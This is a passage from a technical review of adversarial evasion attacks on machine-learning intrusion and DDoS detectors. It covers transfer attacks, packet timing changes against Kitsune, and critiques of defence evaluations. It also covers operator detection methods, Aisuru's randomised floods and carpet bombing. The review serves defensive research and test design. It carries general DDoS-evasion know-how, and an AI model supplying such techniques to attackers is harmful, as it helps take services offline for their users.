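| Sheatsley and colleagues, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 | Full access to the model | Over 95%, on images | Over 95%, on traffic records |
| Chernikova and Oprea, botnet traffic | Full access to the model | No figure | 99% |
| Chernikova and Oprea, malicious domains | Full access to the model | 98%, with impossible records | 0.5% if corrected afterwards, 98.3% if enforced throughout |
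| Grini and colleagues, NSL-KDD, a method that changes every feature | Full access to a stand-in model | Severity 48.0 against a random forest | Severity 4.3 |

Grini and colleagues conclude that the rules make detectors considerably more robust. Their results support only the narrower claim that attacks generated without the rules lose most of their effectiveness when someone enforces the rules afterwards. They did not test a search that obeys the rules from the start, and the domain experiment suggests that such a search can recover nearly all of that effectiveness. The early feature-space figures therefore exaggerate what those particular methods could do in practice, but may not exaggerate what a more careful attacker could do.

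### Attacking one model to fool another

An attacker who cannot see the detector can build a substitute model, find adversarial examples that fool it, and hope that they also fool the real detector. Researchers call this transfer, and it works when the two models have learned similar boundaries between normal and malicious traffic, which is likely if both learned from similar data.

Sheatsley and colleagues split each dataset into five parts and trained a model on each. An altered record that fooled one neural network also fooled another about 73% of the time on average. They also applied one fixed set of changes to every attack record, without recalculating it for each record, and it transferred between neural networks about 97% of the time. Altering three features was sometimes enough to fool one NSL-KDD model on more than 80% of the test records.

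*FENCE* found that examples crafted to fool one model also fooled others far more often when the training data was mostly normal. When the models learned from equal numbers of malicious and normal domains, 40% of the examples that fooled a neural network also fooled a linear model, and 52% fooled a random forest. With 50 normal domains for each malicious one, the figures were 98% and 95%. Chernikova and Oprea suggest that a model trained on mostly normal examples is biased towards classifying everything as normal, and that these weaker models are easier to fool. This matters for real detectors because attacks are usually the minority of the traffic that operators can collect.

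Grini and colleagues found that transfer fell sharply in most cases after filtering. For one method that changes every feature, the severity score fell from 48.0 to 4.3 against a random forest and from 54.4 to 0.2 against one kind of deep network. A method that makes small, targeted changes kept most of its effect on the random forest, falling only from 39.2 to 31.4, and one score rose. The overall drop is too large and consistent to ignore, but the exact figures mean little because the paper does not define severity, which leaves it unclear how the discarded records affect the score.

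In these tests, the stand-in and the target were usually trained on the same dataset, which gives the attacker an advantage he would lack in practice. Someone attacking a shop has no recording of its visitors and would have to train the stand-in on traffic from elsewhere. Models trained on one network can fail badly on another, as the campus test of nPrintML showed, so the attacker's examples might also fail against the shop's detector.

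### Changing the packets themselves

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, altered packets instead of records. Their attacker never sees the model or its decisions. The attacker may know which features the detector uses, since developers often publish them, or may have to guess. The attacker can change the timing of the attack packets and add harmless ones between them, but may not delete or reorder the originals, since that could break the attack. The attacker can add at most one packet for every two originals, and the altered traffic can last at most five times as long as the original.

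The attacker looks for feature values just inside the region that a stand-in model accepts as normal, then searches for permitted changes that bring the real packets close to those values. Aiming for the edge of the normal region requires smaller changes than imitating an average visitor. The attacker trains the stand-in on normal traffic collected from a network he controls. In the experiment, that traffic seems to come from the same recordings as the test data, so even the attacker who knew none of the features had a good idea of what normal traffic looked like.

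Han and colleagues tested this on Kitsune, an autoencoder-based anomaly detector, using six kinds of attack from public recordings. They measured evasion as the share of malicious packets that Kitsune caught before the change and missed afterwards.

| Attack | Evasion, features known | Evasion, no features known | Effect on the attack |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mirai botnet looking for devices | 99.4% | 83.5% | 0.8 s became 2.4 s |
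| Fuzzing (sending odd inputs to find faults) | 98.7% | 82.7% | 3.8 s became 2.9 s |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% | 6.6 s became 26.9 s |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% | 39% less bandwidth |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% | 2.8 s became 11.3 s |
| DDoS flood | 55.9% | 33.1% | 36% less bandwidth |

They replayed the altered traffic on simulated networks to test whether the attacks still worked. The Mirai scan found the same eight devices, the port scan found the same three open ports, and the password guesser made all 60 of its attempts. They could measure only bandwidth for the floods, because they knew too little about the original victims to reproduce the damage.

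The extra packets and time hardly matter to most of these attackers. Someone scanning for open ports loses nothing of value if the scan takes 27 seconds instead of seven. However, most attacks evaded Kitsune noticeably less often under tighter limits of one extra packet for every five and twice the original duration.

The results come from recordings with known faults. The Mirai traffic is the recording in which a simple packet count did better than Kitsune, and three of the other attacks come from CIC-IDS2017. An evasion rate of 99% on such data may partly reflect how easily an attacker can remove patterns that appear only by accident of the recording. The experiment also prepared the altered packets offline, whereas a live attacker would have to send them over a real network, where delays could disturb their timing.

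### How other detectors coped with the flood

Han and colleagues also attacked six kinds of model, each trained once on Kitsune's packet features and once on flow features. Their tables give the share of DDoS traffic that each model caught before the attack, and the share of that caught traffic that evaded the model afterwards. Multiplying the first share by one minus the second gives the detection rate after the attack, which allows a fairer comparison between models with different initial detection rates.

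| Model | Packet features, before | Packet features, after | Flow features, before | Flow features, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kitsune's autoencoders | 97% | 43% | 90% | 61% |
| Neural network classifier | 91% | 45% | 71% | 35% |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 91% | 27% | 73% | 46% |
| Decision tree | 91% | 27% | 73% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 90% | 18% | 74% | 44% |
| Isolation forest | 89% | 73% | 89% | 66% |

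An isolation forest is an anomaly detector that splits the data at random and flags items that end up alone after only a few splits. Of the models compared on packet features, it caught the smallest share of the original flood but by far the largest share of the altered one. Ranking the models by their scores on recorded traffic would therefore have put it last. Its precision on packet features was 0.85, against 0.94 for Kitsune's autoencoders, so a larger share of its alarms were false.

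After the attack, most models performed somewhat better with flow features than with packet features. However, Han and colleagues designed the attack to work packet by packet, and one aimed directly at flow features might have been more effective against them.

### What the same disguise costs a flood

The DDoS flood was the hardest of the six attacks to hide from Kitsune when the attacker knew Kitsune's features. Han and colleagues attribute this to the flood's initial anomaly scores, which were many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks. The attacker's changes reduced the scores by more than 99.99%, but close to half of the traffic originally detected still scored above the threshold.

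The delays also weakened the flood, though not the scans, cutting the flood's rate from 107 to 68 megabits per second. Kitsune only raises alerts, but if an operator blocked everything it flagged, about 3 megabits per second of the original flood would get through, compared with about 39 of the altered one. That is still only a little over a third of the original rate, so the attacker would need nearly three times as many machines to deliver the full 107. Against the isolation forest on packet features, he would need about six times as many.

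Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on the target and on how many machines the attacker has. Cloudflare estimates that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm an ordinary server. By that measure, this flood was only just large enough before the disguise and would have failed after it. An attacker with a large botnet can make up for the loss by adding devices. The delay weakens the flood more than the added harmless packets do, since those packets also help to fill the victim's link.

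Using more machines may also expose the attacker to a detector that adds up all traffic arriving at the website. According to Han and colleagues, Kitsune has no features that depend only on the destination. Each machine in a distributed flood can therefore appear quiet in Kitsune's features while the total keeps growing.

These figures apply to packet floods. None of the experiments tested an application-layer flood of complete web requests. The same trade-off should hold there, but a smaller volume might be enough.

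### Do real attackers need gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues list five powers an attacker may have: reading or altering the training data; knowing the features; knowing the trained model; getting feedback on how the detector judged his traffic (an "oracle"); and changing either the features directly or only the traffic. They conclude that few papers in this area assume a combination that a real attacker would have, although the more recent ones do better. They worry that the number of successful attacks may persuade defenders that every learned detector is unreliable, or lead them to spend money on unrealistic threats.

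The experiments differ widely in what the attacker knows and can change. Sheatsley and colleagues and Chernikova and Oprea mostly assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Alhajjar and colleagues let the attacker check the scores of four classifiers repeatedly and edit the features directly. Han and colleagues give the attacker no access to the model, its training data or its verdicts, and let the attacker change only the packets he sends himself. Their experiment is by far the most realistic of the four, and it also had the least success with floods.

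The objection also has a practical version, similar to Sommer and Paxson's point about the effort and skill that such evasion takes. Attackers will probably try simple changes first and calculate gradients only if all of those fail. Even then, they may find it easier to buy more machines than to learn machine learning.

Simple changes to traffic may be enough to evade a detector. Han and colleagues compared their method with two crude ones that used no feedback, one spacing packets out at random and the other duplicating some of them. Random spacing alone hid 63% of the Mirai scanning from Kitsune. Floods were harder to hide. Across the twelve combinations of model and features, random spacing hid between 0% and 18% of the DDoS traffic that each had caught, and duplication hid between 0% and 30%. On this evidence, changes made without feedback are a real threat when the attack can be slow,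 and a much weaker one when it depends on volume.

Someone attacking a website also gets some feedback, so he can try several easy changes and keep the ones that work. This is roughly the selection that made random changes so effective for Alhajjar and colleagues. The fixed changes that Sheatsley and colleagues found worked on nearly any record, so if something similar exists for real traffic, one skilled person could work it out and sell it to many others. Nobody has shown this for a website's detector. The chat-service trick depended on a flaw in an old dataset, and a seller would have to find a flaw in a detector he cannot inspect.

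Attacks with full access to the detector also test the worst case. A detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it should also withstand one who has to guess. But this holds only if the full-access attack is at least as strong as attacks made with less information. Han and colleagues repeated an earlier traffic-space attack that had full access to the detector, and their own attack, which used only knowledge of the features, evaded detection more often in every comparison. The earlier method had searched less well despite its better information. When a detector survives a laboratory attack, the result may therefore depend as much on the effort that went into the attack as on the detector.

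## Laboratory tests of defences against informed attackers

Developers are usually the first to test a new defence, and they tend to use existing attacks. A determined attacker would study the defence before attacking. An adaptive evaluation therefore uses an attack designed by someone who knows how the completed defence works. Researchers in image classification adopted this standard after stronger attacks had defeated many published defences.

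### How weak tests flatter a defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied mainly on disrupting the gradient that an attacker follows. Athalye and colleagues adjusted their attacks for this and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping changes to the inputs within the limits the developers had set.

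A detector with one feature shows how a gradient can mislead. Suppose that its suspicion score for a sender of r packets per second is

s(r) = 1 − max(0, 50 − r) / 50

The detector's score is 1 at 79, 80 and 81 packets per second. The slope there is zero, so an attack program that follows the slope stays at 80, and the detector wrongly appears robust. An attacker can lower the score to 0.8 simply by trying 40 packets per second, so the detector was not hard to evade even though the attack in the test failed.

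One of the nine defences converted each colour value in a picture into a row of yes-or-no values, a step that has no useful slope for an attacker to follow. Its developers combined this with training on altered pictures and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the real model forwards but calculated slopes from a smooth approximation of the conversion, and accuracy fell to 30%. A model trained on altered pictures without the conversion kept 47%, so adding the conversion had made the model easier to attack.

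They also list signs that a test has run into a misleading gradient. One is that a single-step attack does better than one that takes many small steps, and another is that an attacker without full access does better than one with it. Random guessing may also find successful changes that the gradient missed. The last two signs are that larger permitted changes don't help the attacker and that unlimited changes sometimes fail, even though they would let him turn any input into a different one.

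Developers responded by running their own adaptive tests, but these were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen later defences they chose, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive test. Developers had often mistakenly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so running a standard package of attacks does not count as an adaptive test.

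Carlini (2024) describes a more basic failure in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference, supposedly cut the success rate of the best attacks on small photographs from 29% to 11%. Its published results showed a speech model scoring 84% accuracy normally and 96% under attack, an implausible improvement that should have alerted reviewers. The evaluation code was replacing correct gradients with a poor approximation. When Carlini changed one line, accuracy on altered images fell to 0%. The developers released three revisions, and he found a comparable fault in each.

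These results come mostly from image recognition, but a test of a traffic detector can go wrong in the same ways.

### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. The developer attacks the model during training and adds the altered examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. With model weights w, training data (x, y) and a set Δ of permitted changes, the aim is

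min over w of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's best change and the outer minimum is the developer's response. Nobody can calculate that best change exactly for a large neural network, so the developer trains with whatever attack is available. If that attack is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. In the 2018 study, the two defences that did not rely on misleading gradients both used adversarial training, and neither was perfect.

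Bragg, Dorsey and colleagues (2025), in *Robust DDoS-Attack Classification With 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods*, tested adversarial training on simulated web requests sent to a decoy server. They drew the traffic as images, with lines joining the time, country and address of each request, and trained a neural network to classify sequences of eight images. The network classified every unaltered sequence correctly. When they used the network's gradient to alter the pixels, accuracy fell to 55%, and adversarial training raised it to above 93%.

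The accuracy figures do not show which kind of error the network made. After the alteration, the original network still caught every attack, but its precision was only 0.52. Because the test used equal numbers of attack and normal sequences, this means it wrongly flagged about 90% of the normal ones. The researchers had altered the normal pictures too, which a flooder cannot do to other people's traffic. After adversarial training, the false positive rate under the one-step attack fell to about 1%, but the network missed 14.5% of attacks. Evasion had therefore become easier for a flooder, although the original network was no use to an operator either, because it flagged almost everything.

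The retrained network also shows one of the warning signs. The one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 93%, while a 40-step attack that was allowed slightly larger changes reduced it only to 98.5%. The gradient may be misleading, or the 40-step attack may have overshot, since each step was nearly as large as the whole permitted change. Either way, the test does not show how the network would perform against a well-designed attack. Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try adaptive attacks. Their attacks also changed pixels, and many of the altered pictures probably correspond to no possible set of requests.

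In *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection*, Chehayeb, Fahs and colleagues (2026) used flow records from CIC-DDoS2019. They trained a generative model to produce artificial attack records, then overwrote some of the records' features with values from normal traffic. The detectors used 20 features, and in the hardest test the researchers overwrote the nine that best separated attacks from normal flows. They then retrained the detectors on records with five randomly chosen features overwritten, and also ran detectors on traffic from a simulated live attack.

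| Detector | Altered attacks caught before retraining | After retraining | Simulated live attack caught | Normal live traffic flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 10% | 97% | 1% | 0% |
| Group of five neural networks | 5% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer (a network that weighs features against each other) | 20% | 80% | 69% | 0% |

The random forest scored best on altered records and worst on live traffic. Chehayeb and colleagues do not say outright that the live test used the retrained versions, but it comes after the retraining in their experiments. If so, the forest had probably learned to recognise the generator's records, which helped little with attacks from another source. The group of networks caught the whole live attack only because it flagged everything.

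The scores on altered records can't show whether retraining increased false positives. Every reported F1 score equals 2R/(1 + R) to within rounding, where R is the detection rate. This happens only when precision is 1. Most likely the altered test sets contained no normal traffic, so false positives were impossible. The researchers also tested on the same altered records before and after retraining, and never searched for new ones that would fool the retrained models.

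### Detecting altered records

A defender can also train a model to recognise signs of tampering. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, did this with 6.3 million flow records from a merged collection of public datasets. The study used eight attack methods to alter malicious records until they fooled a neural network, then tested the altered records on fifteen detectors. On average, 56% passed as normal (the paper's abstract gives 41%). Combining nine of the better detectors by voting or similar methods hardly helped, and between 52% and 60% still passed, evidently because the detectors shared weaknesses.

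Alatawi then retrained the detectors to sort records into three classes, normal, attack and altered attack. The average evasion rate fell to 25%, and to 3% for a detector that combined many decision trees. That detector let through none of the records altered by seven of the eight methods, but 27% of those altered by the eighth. Another model correctly identified which method had altered a record 97% of the time.

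That 97% may explain why the defence worked so well. Each method edited numbers in a table and seems to have left its own traces. A model can learn to recognise the traces of eight methods without learning anything about a ninth, or about a person who alters real packets. This may be another case of shortcut learning, except that here the accidental patterns are in the attacks.

The paper gives no false positive rate. With its average F1 of 0.98 over the three classes, the detector could still wrongly flag up to about 3% of normal flows, or 30,000 a day on a site with a million legitimate ones. Alatawi also did not attack the finished detector directly, since all the altered records came from the stand-in network. An informed attacker would look for records that the detector puts in neither the "attack" nor the "altered" class. Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers can often get past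 detectors of altered images by matching the model's internal representation of a natural image. The equivalent for traffic would be to match the detector's internal representation of one real visitor's record.

### Retraining every day

Retraining on recent traffic moves a model's boundary between normal and malicious traffic, so an attack designed for an earlier version may fail. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset divided by day. Each day they retrained three models on a random sample of all the traffic so far, without adding any altered records. The attacker had full access to the first day's model and used its gradient to design attacks for that day and the next two.

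On the first day, a many-step attack cut one neural network's detection rate from 100% to 50%. The network caught 90% when the researchers repeated the attack with gradients one day old, and 86% with gradients two days old. Its false positive rate stayed at about 0.5% or less throughout. A linear model went from catching nothing to catching everything, and its scores returned to their original values to the third decimal place. This is surprising because a linear model trained on overlapping data should keep roughly similar weights, so the result needs repeating.

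The attacker in this experiment never learned that the model had changed. With a fresh copy, he could presumably have succeeded again, but the researchers did not test this. They measured how quickly stolen knowledge of the model goes out of date. Retraining is therefore useful if the attacker needs days to prepare, as they assume, but much less so against a bot's operator, who gets immediate feedback from the website. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to do little against simple changes made without gradients. An update may also expose inputs that the previous model handled correctly.

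### A small network with no added defence

elShehaby and Matrawy then asked whether a neural network's design could make separate defences unnecessary. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they trained and attacked about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the same dataset, varying the number of layers, the number of features and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input.

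The best design was a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. When each feature could shift by half a standard deviation, attacks fooled this network less than 30% of the time. They fooled much deeper ReLU networks that used all 123 features and adversarial training more than half the time. The small network also had an F1 score of 0.995 on unaltered traffic and took about eight seconds to train.

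The researchers argue that each part of their design removes something the attacker could use. They say extra layers bend the decision boundary and give the attacker more routes across it, while extra features let the attacker spread a change over many inputs. They also write that ReLU produces "gradient masking", because a unit with zero output passes no gradient back to the attacker. They count this as a benefit, but by the standards of image research it is a reason to doubt the result.

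Reducing the number of features probably does give real protection. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, shifting every feature by at most ε changes the score by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If every weight is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can move the score by at most 1.5 with 30 features and 6.15 with 123. This limit holds whatever gradient method the attacker uses, but removing features lowers it less if the remaining ones carry larger weights. In the experiments, cutting the number of features from 30 to 12 made some networks easier to fool.

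The ReLU part is much less convincing. ReLU is standard in image networks, which gradient attacks routinely fool, so it can hardly be much of an obstacle to a competent attack. The study used only one family of attacks, all of which followed the gradient. It did not include random search, an attack without gradients, or records altered to fool a network with a smoother activation function, any of which could have shown whether the gradient missed successful changes.

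However, the many-step attacks generally did better than the single-step one, and larger permitted changes fooled more networks. Two of the usual warning signs are therefore absent, and the gradient was of some use. I think the small feature set provides some real robustness and that the advantage of ReLU is unproven until someone repeats the test without gradients.

The comparison with adversarial training is also weaker than it looks. The researchers did not apply adversarial training to the small network, so the models they compared differed in size as well as in defence. Some of the adversarially trained networks with other activation functions were fooled nearly every time, which suggests that their training used too weak an attack or failed for some other reason. Carlini found a similar problem in the SABRE paper, where a badly implemented version of adversarial training made the new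 defence look better.

The attacks often sharply reduced the small network's confidence without changing its verdict. A website operator who wants very few false positives blocks only requests that the model flags with very high confidence. A drop from 99% to 60% would then let the request through, even though the study would count the attack as a failure.

### Features that are costly to change

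Some defences leave the model unchanged and use features that are hard for an attacker to alter. In Lowd and Meek's terms, this raises the minimal adversarial cost. elShehaby and Matrawy mention their earlier work on scoring network features by how easily an attacker could change them, so that developers can keep the resistant ones and drop or mask the rest.

Frequency patterns are one candidate, and a detector called Whisper (2021) relies on them. A program that sends packets in a loop tends to repeat itself, and a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into regular waves, concentrates that repetition at one frequency. Random variation spreads over all frequencies. For a wave of size A in a sequence of N packets, with random variation of standard deviation σ, the ratio between the peak and the random background is

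A²N / 4σ²

With 1,000 packets and random variation as large as the wave, the peak is 250 times the background. To hide the peak, the attacker would need random variation about 16 times as large as the wave. Suppose he sends a packet every 10 milliseconds and the delays rise and fall regularly by 1 millisecond. Adding ordinary random waits with a standard deviation of 16 milliseconds would lengthen the average delay by about 16 milliseconds and cut his rate from 100 packets per second to fewer than 40.

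An attacker who knows about the frequency test can more easily find and remove the cause of the repetition than add noise to hide it. The arithmetic therefore applies only to attackers who do nothing but add noise. Tests of whether a feature is hard to change have to involve an attacker who knows that the detector uses it, because that attacker may find a way to change it that the designer did not consider.

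### Guarantees within a fixed distance

A certified bound replaces testing with proof. For the linear model above, with threshold θ, the verdict on a flagged record x cannot change as long as every feature moves by less than

ε* = (s(x) − θ) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the score is 5, the threshold is 3 and the weights add up to 8, the guarantee holds for shifts of up to 0.25. No attack can break this guarantee, so misleading gradients are no longer a concern.

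Neural networks need a different method. In randomised smoothing, the detector makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to each and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all noisy copies would come out as "attack", the majority verdict stays the same for any change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. More noise extends the guarantee but also blurs the differences between attack and normal traffic, so the detector makes more mistakes on traffic that nobody has altered.

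BARS (2023) brought certified bounds to traffic analysis. Such a bound guarantees that a detector's decision will not change if the input changes by less than a certain distance. The main difficulty is defining a meaningful distance, because traffic has no equivalent of a change too small for a person to notice. A bot that slows from 60 requests per minute to 10 may move far outside the certified radius while remaining just as useful to its owner. The guarantee also covers many small changes that no real traffic could produce. Defenders against floods would rather have a guarantee that covers every version of an attack that can still overload the server, however different it looks.

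### The experiments compared

The table gives the share of altered attack traffic that each detector caught, except in the last row, where the study reported how often attacks fooled the model. I calculated the false positive rates from the published precision and detection rates.

| Defence | Data and attack | Before | After | False positives with the defence | Did the attacker know the defence? |
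|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Bragg and colleagues | Simulated web requests drawn as pictures; one-step pixel changes | 100% | 85.5% | About 1%, down from 90% | Had the gradient, but used only methods seen in training |
| Adversarial training, Chehayeb and colleagues, random forest | CIC-DDoS2019; nine features overwritten | 10% | 97% | Not measured on altered sets | No |
| Detecting altered records, Alatawi | Merged flow datasets; eight methods | 44% | 97% | Not reported; at most about 3% | No, attacked a stand-in |
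| Daily retraining, elShehaby and Matrawy, neural network | CSE-CIC-IDS2018; many-step attack | 50% | 90% after one day, 86% after two | About 0.4% | Knew only the old model |
| Small network, elShehaby and Matrawy | Corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018; three gradient attacks | Over 50% fooled (deep networks) | Under 30% fooled | Not reported under attack | Yes, but used only gradients |

The large gains in the middle three rows come from tests in which the attacker did not respond to the defence. All five tests were feature-space experiments, so none shows whether the altered attacks would still have done damage.

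### A test for a DDoS classifier

A convincing test could be fairly simple. Suppose a classifier scores each visitor to a website over ten-second windows and blocks those above a threshold. As in the earlier example, the server fails at 100,000 requests per second, and ordinary visitors together send 20,000. The developer first freezes the whole system, including its rate limits and fixed rules, and sets the threshold so that it blocks one legitimate request in 10,000. A separate team then attacks the system.

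Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test should at least give the attacker the model's design and training algorithm and let them submit queries. Testers should run the test once on those terms and once with full access to the trained model. The gap between the results shows how much the defence depends on keeping the trained model secret.

The attackers may change anything that a sender controls, such as timing, page choice, headers and the number of requests per machine. They may not edit feature values, other visitors' traffic or properties that routers set. They must send real requests to a copy of the site, so every traffic record they produce is one that could actually occur.

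The attacking team should have unlimited computing time, since an attack that takes longer to calculate still works once it is found. But each request to a live site may get an address blocked, so the test could allow the team no feedback from the detector, then 1,000 verdicts, then 100,000, and report the evasion rate at each level.

The altered flood must still be able to bring the server down without any filtering. The team should measure this at the server, by the share of ordinary visitors who get a page, and record how many machines the disguised flood needs.

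The attackers should try gradient methods, random changes, search without gradients, and traffic that fooled a different model. The evasion rate should count an attack source as a success if any of these methods worked for it, because averaging over methods can greatly understate what an attacker can achieve. If three methods each get a different 30% of the sources through, the average is 30%, but an attacker who picks the right method for each source gets 90% through. If the developer then repairs or retrains the system, the team has to attack the new version.

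The legitimate traffic needs as much care. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 legitimate requests would produce about one false alarm, too few to estimate the rate. A million would produce about 100, enough to estimate it to within roughly 20%. The sample should come from days that the developer did not use for training and include a sale or some other sudden rush of customers.

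The main figures to report are the detection rate at that false positive rate, the traffic left after filtering, the time until filtering starts, and the number of machines and queries the attackers needed. For example, if a botnet sends 1,000,000 requests per second before any disguise, and the server can absorb 80,000 of them on top of its ordinary visitors, the detector must catch at least 92%. If the best disguise halves what each machine can send, the botnet produces only 500,000, and catching 84% is enough. A detector that fell from 99% to 85% against this disguise would still protect the site, but a detection rate of 90% would be too low against a disguise that did not reduce the flood.

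## Operators' records of DDoS attacks

Companies that filter traffic for other networks deal daily with attackers who change their methods when something stops working. Several publish the number, size and duration of the attacks they stopped. Unlike laboratory tests, these records cover real attackers with real targets. But the companies sell protection against these attacks, and each decides for itself what counts as one attack.

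### How operators recognise a flood

*Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025), a post on Cloudflare's blog, describes how the company's system detects packet floods by finding what the packets have in common. Each server samples arriving packets, and a program compares their header fields. If many packets share, for instance, a length and a source port, the program creates several candidate fingerprints from different combinations of the shared values. It counts the sampled packets that match each candidate and favours the one with the most matches. Once the count passes a threshold, the server installs a rule that drops matching packets, and the rule expires after the attack. The servers also send their best fingerprints to one another.

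A loose fingerprint always matches at least as many packets as a strict one, so the system must have some further way to avoid matching customers' packets, which Cloudflare doesn't publish. According to Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works*, the system chooses fields by how strongly each one identifies the attack, so it leaves out the source address when a flood comes from many machines. Detecting and stopping a flood this way takes up to three seconds on average.

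Nothing in this account requires a trained model. Detection at other large operators also seems to depend on rules that engineers write. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024), which compares attack records from industry and universities, lists the thresholds of Akamai and NETSCOUT as hand-crafted. Akamai reroutes customers' traffic through its own network to remove attack traffic, and NETSCOUT collects attack alerts from more than 500 internet providers.

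Machine learning plays a larger part in detecting floods of web requests, where it helps establish what traffic is normal for a site. Cloudflare's *Adaptive DDoS Protection* describes a system that builds a profile from the highest traffic rates of each of the past seven days, for example for each visitor country. The system discards the top 5% of rates as outliers and flags traffic that departs from the rest. It also uses machine-learning models to identify traffic that is probably automated. It only logs flagged traffic unless the customer changes the setting.

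Google relies more heavily on machine learning. Google Cloud's *Adaptive Protection overview* describes models that learn each service's normal traffic for at least an hour, raise an alert when the volume becomes unusual, and identify the header values that distinguish the suspicious requests. The system then proposes a blocking rule and estimates how much normal traffic it would also block. In one example, the rule would stop 95% of the attack and 0.1% of normal traffic. Customers can let the system install such rules automatically, but Google recommends testing them first in a mode that only logs matching requests.

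| System | What it examines | Role of machine learning | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's packet rules | Values that sampled packets share | None described | Drops matching packets |
| Cloudflare's adaptive rules | Departure from the past week's rates | Helps to judge which traffic is automated | Logs only |
| Google's Adaptive Protection | Departure from a service's normal traffic | Detects the flood and writes the rule | Alerts and suggests a rule |

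Google also lists an outcome in which the system cannot create a usable rule. A flood of requests that look like ordinary visitors' requests could cause this, because a model can detect that there are too many requests but be unable to identify which ones to block.

The laboratory attacks on neural networks therefore have little direct relevance to packet floods, at least given the defences operators describe. Attackers gain more by removing whatever their packets have in common or by keeping every counter below its threshold.

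### Random packets and one-minute bursts

The Aisuru botnet has done the first of these on a very large scale. It consists mainly of hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices, and it launched the 29.7-terabit flood that Cloudflare reports stopping automatically. According to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), the devices randomised several header fields and sent packets to an average of 15,000 destination ports per second. One of these fields was the time-to-live counter, which nPrintML had learned to rely on in its benchmark.

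Randomizing packet fields makes an attack harder to fingerprint. A port number can take 65,536 values, so if the attacker chooses source ports at random, any particular port will appear less than once on average in a sample of 10,000 packets, which makes the port useless for matching. Each further random field leaves the detector with less to match on. Cloudflare writes that simple filters had almost no chance of separating this traffic precisely.

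But random destination ports are suspicious, since a real visitor contacts only the ports that a service uses. Cloudflare advises customers to accept traffic on those ports and block the rest, which requires no machine learning. If the flood was spread evenly over all ports and the customer used just one, this rule would let through one packet in 65,536, or about 450 megabits per second. That is still enough to overwhelm an ordinary server, so the customer would need another filter.

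When TCP packets are too random to fingerprint, a second Cloudflare system checks whether each one belongs to a known connection, according to the company's *FAQ*. This method doesn't work for UDP, the protocol of Aisuru's largest floods, because UDP has no connections to track. Cloudflare therefore lets customers supply their own program, which can recognise the packets that their game or telephone service really sends.

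Aisuru's attacks also reach full strength almost at once and stay there for only 30 to 70 seconds. If filtering starts after three seconds, a flood of 29.7 terabits per second has already delivered about 11 terabytes, or 4% to 10% of the burst. Cloudflare can absorb this because its network can carry 500 terabits per second, but a data centre with a 100-gigabit link can't. A filtering service that has to be switched on manually would start only after the attack had ended.

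Short bursts predate 2025; a record flood that Cloudflare stopped in 2024 lasted 65 seconds. Not every short attack is an attempt to evade detection. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) describes NETSCOUT's review of DDoS-for-hire services, websites that launch attacks for paying customers. Every service in the review preset its order form to one 60-second attack, so some customers may have left the default unchanged.

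Short attacks are becoming more common, but sources disagree on how quickly. In NETSCOUT's data, attacks lasting a minute or less rose from 1.6% of the total to 3.1% in the first half of 2026. NETSCOUT's own summary dates the 1.6% figure to the second half of 2025, but Help Net Security dates it to the second half of 2023, so the share roughly doubled in either six months or two and a half years. At Cloudflare, the share of packet-level attacks that ended in under ten minutes rose from 89% in the third quarter of 2025 to 96% a year later.

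Basic facts about the largest attack are uncertain. Cloudflare dates it to both 6 and 31 October in a single document, and counts it in its figures for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. Cloudflare also published two estimates of the Aisuru botnet's size within weeks of each other, one of 500,000 devices and one of one to four million.

### Carpet bombing

Carpet bombing spreads a flood over many addresses in one network, which keeps the traffic counter for each address low. If an attacker sends 100 gigabits per second to a provider's block of 1,024 addresses, each address receives about 98 megabits per second. A detector that raises an alarm at 200 megabits per second per address would miss the attack even as the traffic filled the provider's link.

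The detector has to add up the traffic for the whole block, and the sum is a much better signal than any single address. Suppose each customer's traffic has a standard deviation of 50 megabits per second. An extra 98 megabits is then about two standard deviations, which ordinary downloads will often produce. If the customers' traffic varies independently, the standard deviation for the whole block is

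50 × √1,024 = 1,600 megabits per second

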